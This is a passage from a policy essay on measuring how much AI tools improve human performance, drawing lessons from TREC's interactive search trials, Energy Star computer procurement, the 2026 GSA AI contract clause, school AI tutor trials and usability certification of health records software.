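The averages alone don't support such a strong conclusion. On the new topics, the searchers' gain was almost exactly as large as the gain in the automatic score, and a trial with 24 people and six topics was too small to confirm the searchers' gain. Results on individual topics are better evidence that the measures differ. All of the searchers' gain came from the question about Cuban sugar. On a question about falling birth rates, Okapi's automatic score was four times the baseline's, yet searchers did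 no better with Okapi. On two other topics, Okapi's automatic score was lower than the baseline's, but searchers did no worse with it.

Turpin and Hersh published a second experiment in 2001, using factual questions and another 24 people. The better system again had a clearly higher automatic score (0.35 against 0.27), but people still did not answer significantly more questions with it. Smith and Kantor point out in *User Adaptation* that users of the weaker system entered three times as many queries to get comparable results.

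Smith and Kantor tested this kind of compensation in 2008. They had 36 people look for good sources on 12 topics through what appeared to be Google. For some searches, one group unknowingly received results starting from Google's 300th. This group found as many good sources as the others by changing how they searched. A centaur evaluation that counted only right answers would have rated the two systems equally. Such an evaluation also has to record people's time and effort, or it will miss much of what a good tool does for them.

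Later studies with more topics found a clearer link. In *The Good and the Bad System*, Al-Maskari, Sanderson and colleagues had 56 students search on 56 topics. For each topic, the researchers chose the engines with the highest and lowest automatic scores out of three. The better engine's average score was four times as high (0.20 against 0.05), and people using it saved about one and a half times as many relevant documents (3.37 against 2.21). Where the two engines' scores were close, the difference in documents saved was not significant.

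Automatic scores in search therefore predicted help for people, but large gaps between systems shrank once people used them, as they did in ChatBench.

Asking people which system they prefer is much cheaper than measuring how well they do with each one. For *Do User Preferences and Evaluation Measures Line Up?* (2010), Sanderson, Paramita and colleagues showed pairs of result lists to 296 people recruited online, who tended to prefer the list with the higher automatic score. The study cost just under $60. But people's preferences and satisfaction can fail to reflect real differences in their performance. On the 14 topics where Al-Maskari and colleagues found the widest gap between engines, people saved 5.0 relevant documents with the better engine and 3.2 with the worse, but were not significantly more satisfied with the better one.

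### Why the interactive track faded

By 2000 participation had fallen from nine groups to six. In 2001 the track turned to observing people as they searched the live web. The abstracts in NIST's *Proceedings* (2001) show both the value and the difficulty of this work. A team at Rutgers University asked some of its 34 participants to type whole questions or statements instead of keywords. Their queries were twice as long, and longer queries led to better results. An automatic test with fixed queries could not have shown this. But Hersh's team found that people completed almost every task in the time allowed, so the tasks were too easy to reveal differences between systems.

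The track returned to controlled experiments in 2002, still with six groups (NIST, *Proceedings*, 2002). In 2003 interactive work continued as part of a track on web search (Craswell, Hawking and colleagues, *Overview of the TREC 2003 Web Track*, 2004). A new track that year was meant to "bring the user out of hiding" by giving systems more information about the person searching. Between 2015 and 2017 another TREC track replaced the searcher with a simulator (*A Re-classification of Information Seeking Tasks and Their Computational Solutions*, 2019).

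People who later organised similar trials in Europe had problems that help to explain the decline. In *Lessons Learned from the CHiC and SBS Interactive Tracks*, Bogers, Gäde and colleagues (2017) report that teams often found it difficult to recruit participants and ended up with small groups of students and colleagues. Organisers changed the design as they learned from each round, which made it hard to keep a stable framework. Researchers who did not take part most often cited clashes with their teaching. Bogers and colleagues suspect that a yearly cycle is too short for studies with people and recommend continuous trials with a workshop every 18 to 24 months.

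The results were also hard to interpret. A long session can mean that a person is absorbed or stuck, and the field had no agreed way to tell which. Kelly (2009) adds in *Methods for Evaluating Interactive Information Retrieval Systems with Users* that people vary in motivation, knowledge of the topic and expectations of the study, and that researchers often have no established way to measure these things.

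Ellen Voorhees of NIST defends the automatic approach. She acknowledges that ranking documents for a fixed query is only part of what a searcher needs, but says that leaving out the variation between people makes experiments cheaper and more sensitive. In *The Evolution of Cranfield* (2019), whose title refers to the English college where the method began, she argues that automatic testing succeeded largely because of its limitations and that it greatly improved search in practice.

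TREC's record supports her on the pace of research. But somebody still has to check that the simplified task predicts what people can do, and Sanderson and colleagues note that early researchers rarely did. Experiments to check this came years after the field had adopted the scores. A funder of AI research could avoid this delay by paying for a regular trial with people alongside the automatic tests, to find out which automatic scores deserve attention.

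### What a grant condition could ask for

Teams had good reasons to use TREC voluntarily. Among researchers who had used its test collections, 85% called them very important to their work, while 55% of workshop attendees said the same of the workshops. The reusable data seems to have attracted researchers more than the workshops did. Assistive trials produce less reusable data, because a record of one person working with one model can't show how that person would do with the next model. A funder that wants assistive scores may therefore have to make them a condition of its grants.

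Such a condition could require anyone who uses public money to build an AI tool for doctors, teachers or programmers to report its uplift for those people. This need not be expensive. The 24 participants in the experiment by Hersh and colleagues each gave three and a half hours, or 84 hours in total. Paying them $60 an hour would cost about $5,000, before the cost of staff and marking.

A badly designed trial can easily waste the money, though. The 1997 trial involved up to 48 hours of searching on six topics. Al-Maskari and colleagues used about 52 hours but spread them over 56 topics, with seven minutes for each search. They were looking for a much larger difference, so the two studies aren't directly comparable. Still, when tasks vary more than people do, as they did in the 1997 trial, a grant holder should usually spend extra hours on new tasks before adding people to the existing ones.

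If a grant condition let each grant holder choose its own tasks and testers, it would recreate the interactive track's problem: every project would report that its tool helped, and nobody could compare the results. The funder would need to supply every project with the same set of tasks, pool of participants and control system. For AI, the control could be an open-weight model, which testers can download and keep unchanged for years. Laboratories could then measure their results against the same control from year to year, but they would still need large samples, as the 1997 trial shows.

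A public funder could afford such a programme. NIST and its partners spent an average of $1.5 million a year on TREC, in 2009 dollars. That is less than 0.1% of federal spending on AI research, based on the figures Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson cite. Trials with skilled professionals would cost more than TREC, but even ten times as much would be under 1%.

Funders would have more trouble reaching the leading AI developers than finding the money. These companies rely on investors and customers, so conditions on research grants do not bind them. TREC also lost influence over companies as they grew. Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, told Rowe and colleagues that TREC had mattered less in web search since the early 2000s, because its collections had not kept up in size with those the search companies used. This was partly because NIST was unsure in the 1990s whether it could legally copy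 and redistribute web pages.

Funders did influence companies indirectly, through methods and people. In the survey, 71% of respondents had applied TREC's evaluation methods to other data, and 84% of the academics thought taking part as a graduate student improved job prospects. One researcher at a web search company valued recruits who had worked with TREC's materials because they already had practical experience of how search systems work. A funder of assistive trials could likewise train people to run them, some of whom would go on to work for AI developers.

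## Government purchasing: Energy Star computers and AI contracts

A condition on government purchases reaches any company that wants to sell to the government, while a condition on research grants binds only the people who apply for them. In 1993 the US government told its agencies to buy only desktop computers that could save power. Most new computers had the feature within three years, though many never used it.

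### A test that manufacturers could easily pass

In 1990, computers used about 5% of the electricity consumed by US businesses and public buildings. *Energy Star Computers* (Johnson and Zoi, 1992) describes how the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set out to reduce this. Computers sat idle for about 80% of the time they were on, and surveys suggested that people left 30% to 40% of them running overnight and at weekends. Screen savers didn't help, because an idle desktop computer drew almost as much power as a busy one.

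Laptops already had chips that could put the machine to sleep without losing any work. Manufacturers told the EPA that they had not done the same for desktops mainly because there was no market for it. The EPA considered three ways to create one:

- **A cap on power.** This was simple, but it would have favoured weak machines and ignored the hours when nobody was working.
- **Energy used per person.** This came closest to what the EPA cared about. But it depended on people's habits and settings, which manufacturers barely controlled and the EPA could not easily verify.
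- **A sleep function.** A computer would pass if it could drop to a low-power state when idle.

The EPA chose the sleep function and set the limit at 30 watts, about 70% below normal use. A computer that could sleep would therefore pass even if it used more power when running than one that failed because it could not sleep. Johnson and Zoi accepted this flaw because buyers were unlikely to be choosing between two such different machines. Manufacturers that signed a voluntary agreement could put the new Energy Star logo on any model that passed.

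### The 1993 order

President Clinton extended Energy Star to government purchases in April 1993 with Executive Order 12845, *Requiring Agencies To Purchase Energy Efficient Computer Equipment* (1993). Agencies had 180 days, or until 18 October, to make sure that all the personal computers, monitors and printers they bought met Energy Star requirements. Suppliers had to ship the equipment with the sleep function switched on. An agency could make an exception if no suitable model was on sale, if the extra cost was significant, or if its work required something else.

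The order calls the government the world's largest buyer of computer equipment but gives no market share. Johnson and Zoi put federal purchases at more than $4 billion.

Manufacturers complied quickly. By early 1996, more than 70% of new PCs and nearly all new monitors had power management, according to EPA estimates in *Energy End-Use Forecasting*. Koomey, Piette and colleagues found in *Efficiency Improvements In U.S. Office Equipment* (1996) that the feature added almost nothing to the price. The EPA had spent at most a few million dollars on the programme.

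The order influenced manufacturers because it was easy to meet. Anyone with a power meter and an idle computer could run the test, and engineers had already solved the technical problem for laptops. A manufacturer that wanted federal sales had little reason to keep a separate, wasteful model for everyone else. It is uncertain how much of the change came from the order, since the voluntary programme was already under way and the logo also appealed to private buyers.

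### Computers that never slept

The savings depended on whether the machines went to sleep when idle. In 1996 Koomey and colleagues estimated that about 10% of Energy Star computers and monitors had power saving switched on. *Measured energy savings and performance of power-managed personal computers and monitors* reports an audit of several dozen machines that found a similar share for computers (11%) but a much higher one for monitors (about two thirds). Power saving was generally easier to set up on monitors and less likely to interfere with how the system ran.

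In *PC and Monitor Night Status*, Nordman, Meier and Piette reviewed 17 studies, mostly of public institutions. They estimated that power saving worked in 35% of Energy Star computers and 65% of monitors. In one audit of 70 computers, power saving was turned on in about half but worked in only 10%. One widely used version of Windows did not support power saving without extra software.

In one of Johnson and Zoi's examples, a computer and monitor together draw 135 watts when awake and 30 watts when asleep. Nights and weekends make up about 75% of the year, or 6,570 hours. If the owner never turns the equipment off, a working sleep function saves about 690 kilowatt-hours over those hours, worth $55 at their assumed price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Equipment whose sleep function doesn't work saves none of this electricity, even though it carries the same Energy Star logo.

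The EPA tightened its rules in 1995 to require manufacturers to ship all Energy Star computers with the sleep feature on. Even so, the EPA's *ENERGY STAR Product Retrospective* later estimated that the feature was on in about 95% of office monitors but only 25% of office desktops. The California Energy Commission (2021) reports a study of 407 office desktops in which 13% had their sleep settings on, although more than 56% of the users said theirs were.

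The 1993 order required agencies to mention the sleep function in computer training and to report each year on the exceptions they had made. It did not require anyone to check how many computers were asleep at night, though a person could have done this by walking through an office after hours. A buyer of AI that tests only what the product can do may likewise fail to notice that people don't use it or that it slows them down, even if it passes every benchmark.

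### US rules for buying AI

In 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set the current framework for how federal agencies buy and use AI. In memo M-25-22, it told agencies how to buy AI and which terms to put in their contracts. Memo M-25-21 covered how agencies use AI and required impact assessments for some systems. In July 2025, an executive order directed agencies to buy only language models that follow "unbiased AI principles", meaning that a model should be truthful and politically neutral. Later that year, OMB explained how agencies should write these principles into contracts.

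None of these principles concerns whether officials work better with the product. A model could satisfy them by answering factual questions accurately and even-handedly with no official involved.

The General Services Administration (GSA) arranges contracts that other agencies can use. It also runs USAi, a platform where agencies can try models from several developers. In 2026 the AI testing centre at NIST signed an agreement with GSA to support the evaluation of AI for USAi at the purchasing stage. The centre has since published draft guidance on measuring uplift. The agreement connects a large buyer with people who know how to run assistive trials, but it doesn't commit either to running one.

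GSA's own contract clause took longer. The agency published a draft in March 2026 and extended the comment deadline after industry objections, as *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026) reports. A revised draft in June drew more than 75 comments. The final clause took effect on 19 October as a temporary departure from GSA's normal regulations, with formal rulemaking to follow. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that the clause covers chatbots, AI agents, document tools and similar products if a language model is a material feature and handles government data. The clause does not cover AI that a contractor uses only internally.

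### What the GSA clause lets an agency test

*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the clause allows the government to run "automated assessments" of a model. These can check whether the model is biased, inaccurate or unsafe, and whether it volunteers ideological views that nobody asked for. They can also cover "other factors" that the government chooses. At any time, the government may also suspend use of the model.

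Law Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, adds that the tests apply to the system as the contractor set it up for government users. This is valuable because an agency's version of a product may have different instructions, documents and safeguards from the one that scored well at launch. The contractor must also make its best efforts to supply the tools for running the tests.

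"Other factors" is broad enough to include helpfulness. An agency could give the system a thousand incomplete benefit applications and count how often it asks for the missing document. The agency could also test whether the system explains its reasoning clearly enough for simulated officials to catch a planted mistake. It would learn more about how well the system assists people from either test than from an exam score.

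The word "automated" is the main obstacle. A centaur evaluation needs people, so the clause's testing right does not clearly cover one. An agency could probably still run a trial under its ordinary right to use what it has bought. In the March draft of GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), that right covered any lawful government purpose. But the testing right doesn't require a contractor to help with such a trial or report an assisted score. It also doesn't set a baseline or pass mark, or tie payment to the result.

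Under the March draft, the government could also keep its tests secret. Secrecy would stop developers from training on the questions, a problem that affected SWE-bench Verified. But other buyers couldn't use the scores, and developers couldn't work to improve scores they never see. An agency could avoid both problems by publishing the method and results but keeping the individual test cases private.

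The vagueness of "other factors" worries some observers. In Will (2026), *‘Hallelujah’*, Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, accepts that the government should test for bias but fears that officials could use "ideological content" as a pretext to reject a company. A measure of how many more cases officials decide correctly would be harder to misuse this way, provided the agency fixed the scoring rule before seeing any bids.

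In England, by contrast, a public body called the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the health service on which treatments and technologies are worth paying for. In its evidence standards for digital health products, NICE asks developers for studies of the benefits they advertise and for evidence that those benefits appear in ordinary use. It extended the standards in 2022 to cover AI that changes as it learns. The requirements are strictest for software that diagnoses illness, treats it or guides decisions about care. English buyers therefore have a standard for checking whether a product improves care before they buy it, whereas the GSA clause gives American buyers a right to test the software itself. But NICE's standards are guidance, and a hospital can buy a product that doesn't meet them.

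### How much weight the buyer has

The US government is a much smaller customer for the leading AI developers than it was for computer manufacturers. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). OpenAI's was $10 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Their combined annual revenue at that rate was $108 billion.

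To account for a tenth of that, the government would have to spend almost $11 billion a year with them, more than three times what it spends on AI research. The known contracts are far smaller. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each, an amount Anthropic now earns in about 26 hours.

Developers can also refuse to sell under particular terms. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that companies warned GSA they might sell to the government through other channels. The software company Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule. An industry coalition objected that contractors "can only be responsible for matters within their control", which is similar to the EPA's reason for rejecting a measure of energy per user. An assistive trial partly answers this objection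 if the same officials use every bidder's product, because differences in the results then come mainly from the products.

The government has nevertheless shown that it will use its buying power forcefully. Hayes, Shirley and Timm, three lawyers who advise contractors, recount that early in 2026 it ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Anthropic had sought assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that a California court found a parallel designation unconstitutional in August, but an appeals court let the Pentagon's stand in September.

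The dispute was about who decides how the military uses a model, so it does not show that the government would drop a supplier over a poor assistive score. It may even make such scores harder to introduce, because a company that saw a rival lose its federal customers has reason to distrust any test that gives officials a lot of discretion.

Public money has more influence in health care and education. US government insurance programmes paid for 43% of the country's health spending in 2023, or roughly $2.1 trillion. Spending 1% of that on AI tools would come to $21 billion a year, about a fifth of the two developers' combined revenue. But hospitals and doctors choose the software, so the government would have to influence their choices through its payment terms, as it did to spread electronic health records.

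Public funds cover an even larger share of school spending (92%), but about 13,000 districts divide the purchasing, and few could test a product on their own. A state could run one trial for all its districts, or several large districts could share the cost of one.

### What school buyers could ask for

Three trials of AI tutors published in 2026 show that measuring gains in learning is practical, and that a buyer can't safely assume them.

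| Trial | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* | Eight weeks of teacher-led use | Maths scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations |
| Oreopoulos and Low, *One Click Away* | 18 middle schools in Tennessee | Small gains, similar to those from the same software without an AI tutor |
| Liu and colleagues, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* | 30 instructors at a US university | Final grades fell by 0.37 standard deviations |

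The gain in Sierra Leone would move a middle-ranked student up to about the 60th percentile, and the loss at the American university would move one down to about the 36th. The trials show why a school needs evidence from conditions like its own, but they can't show which product is best because the tutors, ages and subjects all differed.

The details suggest that a tender should also ask suppliers to report use, not just access, because students in Tennessee seldom used the tutor, much as office computers seldom went into sleep mode. In Sierra Leone the stronger students gained most, so a district that wants to help students who are behind should ask for their results separately. The Tennessee comparison is especially useful because it separates the AI's contribution from that of the practice software around it.

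A reliable trial has to be fairly large. Suppose a state wants an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.26 standard deviations at the usual 5% level of significance. If it assigned students individually, the number needed in each group would be about

n = 15.7 / d² = 15.7 / 0.26² ≈ 232

where d is the gain in standard deviations. Schools usually have to assign whole classes, and students in the same class tend to resemble one another. With classes of 25, and 15% of the variation in scores lying between classes, the number must be 4.6 times as large. That means about 43 classes in each group and 2,150 students in all. A single school could not manage this, but a state could do so easily. It could make do with fewer classes if it adjusted for students' earlier test scores.

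### A sample criterion for a caseworker's tool

Suppose an agency wants an AI tool to help caseworkers decide who qualifies for a housing benefit, and the law requires a person to make each decision. Three companies bid. The tender could include the following criterion:

1. The agency selects 200 past cases, and three senior officials agree on the right decision for each. Bidders never see the cases.
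2. The agency picks 60 of its caseworkers at random, and each bidder may train them for two hours.
3. Each caseworker decides 40 different cases: ten with the existing tools and ten with each bidder's product. The agency rotates the cases so that three people decide each one under each condition.
4. A bid fails if the product might plausibly make decisions worse by more than two percentage points, judged by the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for uplift.
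5. The agency ranks the remaining bids by their value per case, minus the price per case.

The value per case is

V = eU + w(T₀ − T)

where U is the uplift in the share of correct decisions, e is the cost of a wrong decision, w is the cost of a caseworker's minute, and T₀ and T are the minutes spent on a case with the existing tools and with the new product. Suppose that a wrong decision costs $300 in appeals, repayments and hardship, and that a caseworker's time costs $1 a minute. The results might look like this:

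| | AI alone | Caseworker's correct decisions | Uplift (points) | Minutes per case | Value per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing tools | – | 80% | – | 30 | – |
| Bidder A | 81% | 83% | 3 | 18 | $21 |
| Bidder B | 74% | 87% | 7 | 26 | $25 |
| Bidder C | 78% | 86% | 6 | 33 | $15 |

Bidder A has the best score on its own and saves the most time, but B wins if their prices are equal. The choice depends on the cost the agency assigns to a mistake, and A would win if that cost were below $200. The agency should therefore publish the figure in the tender, where claimants and their advocates can challenge it.

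With 600 decisions under each condition, the margin of error on each uplift is a little over four points, assuming the decisions are independent. B's uplift is clearly above zero. A's could be anywhere from about −1 to 7 points, which just passes the fourth rule. The caseworkers would spend about 1,070 hours deciding cases and up to 360 hours in training, which would cost about $86,000. The senior officials' time might add $18,000. The trial is cheap for an agency that decides half a million cases a year, which would gain $12.5 million a year from B before paying for B itself. A small office would do better to rely on a larger agency's results.

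The agency should then check the winner in real use, which the 1993 order did not require for computers. It could give the tool to half its offices, chosen at random, for the first six months. Senior officials would review 600 decisions from each half without knowing which half each decision came from, and the agency would record how often caseworkers opened the tool. It could hold back 15% of the fee unless uplift reached 3.5 points, half of what B achieved in the trial. If the offices were otherwise alike, a tool that really added seven points would miss this target by chance about one time in 20, and a tool that added nothing would reach it about as often.

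Developers replace their models often, so the agency would need to repeat part of the trial. Under the GSA clause, a contractor must make reasonable efforts to give the agency access to both the old and new versions for at least 30 days before replacing a model, or 15 days for a minor update. The same 60 caseworkers could each decide ten new cases with each version in a little over one working day, enough to reveal a drop of about four points. But Law Zava points out that when another company controls the model's retirement, the contractor only has to pass on the news within five business days and do its best to arrange access to the replacement. An agency that buys through a reseller might then have to switch before it could finish the test.

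## Standards bodies: usability test reports for health records software

Agencies that run their own trials, like the one buying a caseworker's tool, can't easily compare results when they use different tasks and staff. A standards body can help by publishing one specification for everyone. Its members, usually companies, officials and technical specialists, agree on a document that buyers and regulators may then adopt. In the late 1990s, one such group wrote a standard for reporting how well people do tasks with a piece of software. The US government later required this kind of test for certifying electronic health records software.

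### The Common Industry Format

NIST began the project in October 1997 because software buyers had little information about how easy products were to use. It coordinated a group of software suppliers, large customers, consultants and academics. They pooled the report formats their organisations already used and, over four workshops, turned them into the Common Industry Format. Boeing, Oracle and Microsoft were among the partners, according to NIST's *Usability Standard Achieves International Status* (2005).

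A report in this format describes the users and the tasks, and then gives three kinds of result:

- **Effectiveness** is mainly the share of participants who complete each task correctly.
- **Efficiency** relates that success to the time it took, for example by dividing the completion rate by the average time.
- **Satisfaction** comes from a questionnaire.

A buyer needs the completion rate and the average time as well as efficiency, which is the first divided by the second. Suppose 90% of doctors enter a prescription correctly with product X, in three minutes on average, and 70% do so with product Y, in two minutes. Efficiency is 30% per minute for X and 35% for Y, so Y scores higher even though doctors fail three times as often with it.

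Like the scores from TREC's interactive track, the results in these usability test reports come close to an assistive metric but don't measure uplift, because nobody does the same tasks without the product.

According to its summary, the standard covers how to report a usability test but leaves open how to run one (ISO, 2006). Each supplier can therefore choose its own tasks and testers, so two suppliers can follow the format exactly and still produce figures that a customer can't compare. TREC's interactive track had the same problem when each laboratory recruited its own searchers.

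The American National Standards Institute approved the format in December 2001, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published it as ISO/IEC 25062 in March 2006, more than eight years after the project began. ISO withdrew that edition in April 2025 and prepared a successor with a wider scope.

### How certification came to require a test

The format was voluntary, and NIST first tested it in pilot software purchases. It gained more force in health records software. In 2009 Congress offered doctors and hospitals money to replace paper records, with up to $44,000 per eligible doctor through Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people. To collect the money they had to use certified software, and from 2015 Medicare cut its payments to those who did not. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) ran the certification programme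 and still describes it as voluntary, but few vendors could afford to sell a product that would cost their customers a federal payment.

In 2012 ONC added a requirement called safety-enhanced design to its certification programme. Vendors had to state which user-centred design process, or method of building software around its users, they had followed. They also had to test the finished product on users and file a report based on the Common Industry Format. The requirement covered eight functions where a mistake could injure a patient, such as electronic prescribing, medication lists and checks for dangerous drug interactions. Private bodies authorised by ONC checked the paperwork and issued the certificates.

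Vendors did not have to reach a particular score. A product on which half the doctors chose the wrong dose could in principle pass, as long as the vendor reported the result.

### What the vendors filed

Raj Ratwani and colleagues at MedStar Health's National Center for Human Factors checked the filed reports in a study that the medical journal JAMA published in 2015. They started from 50 of the largest vendors and analysed reports from 41. Fourteen of the 41 (34%) had not stated a design process, although certification required it. The reports on testing were also poor, as Health Data Management's *EHR Vendors Not Meeting ONC Usability Testing Standards* sets out:

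- 63% of vendors tested fewer than 15 people, the recommended minimum.
- 17% included no physicians in tests of software meant for physicians.
- 12% gave too little detail to show whether any physicians had taken part.

All of these products were certified anyway. McCann stresses in *Many ONC-certified EHRs actually fail to meet certification standards* that independent certifiers had approved products that did not meet the requirements.

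Some of the findings are more serious than others. Lacking a design process broke a rule, so the certifiers should have caught it. Testing fifteen participants was only a recommendation, so a vendor that tested eight broke no rule on numbers. Ratwani also acknowledged that some vendors might have had a design process but not reported it. The study's suggestion that weak testing "may be a major factor" in doctors' trouble with the software is plausible, but the study did not test it.

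Some arithmetic shows what a test of 15 people can do. If a fault trips up one user in ten, the chance that at least one of n participants will run into it is

1 − 0.9ⁿ

which is 79% for 15 participants, 65% for ten and 41% for five. A small test is therefore a good way to find faults that the vendor can fix before release.

It is a bad way to establish a success rate. If all of the n participants complete a task, the highest failure rate still consistent with the result, at 95% confidence, is

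1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If every participant completes a task, the true failure rate could still be as high as 18% with 15 participants, or 26% with ten, at 95% confidence. A tester would need about 200 users per product to distinguish a 90% success rate from an 80% one. The reports could help a vendor improve its own software, but even from perfect reports a hospital would have learned little about which product to buy.

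ONC tightened the rule in October 2015, a month after the study appeared, to require at least ten participants for each function. This ruled out the smallest tests, but vendors could still write their own tasks, and ONC still set no pass mark.

### Errors after certification

Two later studies suggest that certification left serious problems in place. *Electronic Health Record Usability Issues and Potential Contribution to Patient Harm* (Howe, Adams and colleagues, 2018) searched about 1.7 million safety reports that health care staff, mostly in Pennsylvania, filed between 2013 and 2016. Of these, 557 explicitly suggested that the usability of a health record had contributed to possible harm. Most of the patients involved may have needed only extra monitoring. The researchers put two reports in the most serious category, for problems that could have made life-saving treatment necessary or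 caused death.

That is a tiny share of the reports, but it is probably an undercount, because the researchers considered only reports that named a vendor or product, and staff have little reason to name either when they describe an accident. But a report gives one employee's view of what went wrong and can't prove that better software would have prevented it.

Ratwani, Savage and colleagues (2018) tested this more directly in *A usability and safety analysis of electronic health records*. At each of four sites, 12 to 15 emergency physicians did the same six tasks on their own hospital's system, which came from either Epic or Cerner, then the two largest vendors. One task was to order prednisone, a steroid, in doses that fall over several days. The share of physicians who made an error on this task ranged from 17% at the best site to 50% at the worst. On some tasks, physicians at the slowest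 site took nine times as long as those at the fastest.

The exact percentages are uncertain because there were so few physicians at each site. But every site used the same tasks, so the researchers could compare results across sites, which nobody could do with the vendors' filings. Hospitals also adapt these systems to their own needs, so a vendor's test before sale can't show how safe the installed version will be.

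### From testing to attestation

In 2024 the usability requirement came close to covering AI. ONC had extended its rules on decision support, the part of a health record that offers warnings and recommendations, to predictive tools such as sepsis alerts. A correction in the Federal Register (2024) confirms that ONC meant to add decision support to the functions that needed usability testing. Vendors would then have had to show that users could operate these features, but not that the features helped them treat patients better.

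In December 2025 ONC proposed to drop 34 of the programme's 60 criteria, including safety-enhanced design. According to the law firm Reed Smith's summary, ONC's reasons were that most vendors already followed the underlying practices, few people used the published reports, and the administrative costs were no longer justified.

ONC's final rule, released on 26 October 2026, removes only 14 criteria and revises seven. It keeps the usability requirement in a weaker form. Gayed (2026) reports in *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34* that vendors will attest to safety-enhanced design instead of running the formal laboratory test. Most of the rule takes effect on 28 December.

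The rule also ends a separate duty to disclose facts about predictive tools. Since January 2025, vendors had been required to make 31 items of information available, including who funded a tool, what data it was trained on and how well it performed (Nonalgorithmic, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?*, 2026). According to Gayed, ONC concluded that busy clinicians made little use of this information.

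ONC has a point about the reports, since few people will read a document that affects no licence or payment and that buyers can't use to compare products. But ONC could have tried to fix that by making the results comparable. Ratwani's team could expose the gaps in 2015 because vendors had to file their test results, and if the filings stop, nobody can repeat the study.

ONC had planned to drop its privacy and security criteria in the same rule too, but kept them after health care providers objected. Small and rural providers were especially worried because they lack the bargaining power to write such features into their contracts. They have the same problem with usability. A rural clinic can't run a test of two competing products with 200 doctors, or make a vendor run one.

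### What AI standards now specify

The best-known international standard for AI, ISO/IEC 42001, dates from 2023 and applies to organisations. A company that adopts it sets policies for its AI systems, assesses their risks and effects on people, assigns responsibilities, monitors results and corrects failures. An outside auditor can then certify the company. The certificate is evidence of orderly management, but the standard doesn't require any product to make its users better at their work. A company could choose to monitor uplift, and an auditor would check that it had followed its own plan.

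ISO also has standards for testing, including a 2022 technical specification on how to measure the performance of systems that sort things into categories. The specification deals with the system's own mistakes, so it belongs with autonomy benchmarks.

*A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (Lane, 2026), a report that NIST commissioned, repeats NIST's earlier finding that relatively few projects of ISO's main AI committee had focused on measurement. None of them covered how to measure the societal effects of AI systems in use.

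European law comes nearer to requiring an assistive test. The EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, such as those that assess loan applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer should be able to understand the system's limits, avoid trusting it too much, and override or stop it. Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are writing the technical standards, including one on logging, transparency and human oversight. Once the European Commission accepts such a standard, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal duty. A test written into the standard would therefore influence every company that wanted this protection.

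There is still time to write one. The Commission originally asked for the standards by April 2025, but they were late. An amendment to the Act then postponed the duties for some high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and for others to 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

A standard could treat oversight as a design feature, which a developer satisfies with an override button and a training manual. Or it could measure whether overseers improve the decisions. Suppose that an AI system wrongly decides a share m of loan applications, that staff catch and correct a share c of its mistakes, and that they wrongly overrule a share f of its sound decisions. Oversight then raises the share of correct decisions by

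cm − f(1 − m)

If the system is wrong on 100 applications in 1,000, and staff catch 70% of the mistakes but overrule 5% of the sound decisions, they correct 70 errors and add 45, so errors fall from 100 to 75. If a better model makes only 50 mistakes and the staff behave as before, they correct 35 errors and add about 48. The bank then ends up with 63 errors, compared with 50 if it had used the model alone.

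Both versions would pass an inspection that checked for an override button. Only a test with people would show that oversight had begun to do harm, and that the bank should retrain its staff or show them fewer cases. There are reasons besides accuracy to keep a person in charge, since an applicant may want someone who can hear an appeal, but a regulator should know how much accuracy is lost by doing so.

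### Which kind of standard could carry an assistive metric

Standards differ in what they fix, and this decides how much use they would be to an institution that wants assisted scores.

| Kind of standard | What it fixes | Example | Use for an assistive metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | How an organisation works | ISO/IEC 42001 | Can require that a company runs assisted tests |
| Reporting format | What a test report contains | Common Industry Format | Makes a test easier to check, but not to compare |
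| Test method | Tasks, participants, procedure and scoring | ISO's 2022 specification, for systems tested alone | Makes scores from different laboratories comparable |
| Minimum score | The result a product must reach | Energy Star's 30-watt limit | Decides which products pass |

A test method is the best type of standard for this purpose. For a lawyers' drafting assistant, for instance, it would specify how to recruit the lawyers, how many take part, how much training they get, which tools the comparison group uses and how graders combine quality with time. The recruitment rule matters most, and an independent laboratory should apply it so that vendors can't pick their own testers. NIST's draft practices for uplift studies could supply some of this material.

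A minimum score is harder to justify as a general standard. Thirty watts is the same amount of power in every office, but six points of uplift may be impressive for specialists and disappointing for trainees. Companies that sell the products also sit on the committees, and a body that works by consensus tends to choose a threshold that most of them already meet. A hospital or benefits agency knows the consequences of its own mistakes, so it is better placed to set the pass mark, using scores from the common method.

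The rules for recruiting people and calculating uplift don't depend on which model is being tested, so a committee could leave them unchanged for years while a laboratory writes new private tasks every few months. The usual objection, that standards are too slow for a field that moves this fast, does apply to a list of test questions, which would be useless on an eight-year timescale.

### Judging whether a standard works

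Nobody planned at the outset to find out whether safety-enhanced design reduced errors. Such gaps are common, and Lane reports that there is no formal or shared method for measuring whether developing standards advances innovation and trust, the usual aims of standards in AI.

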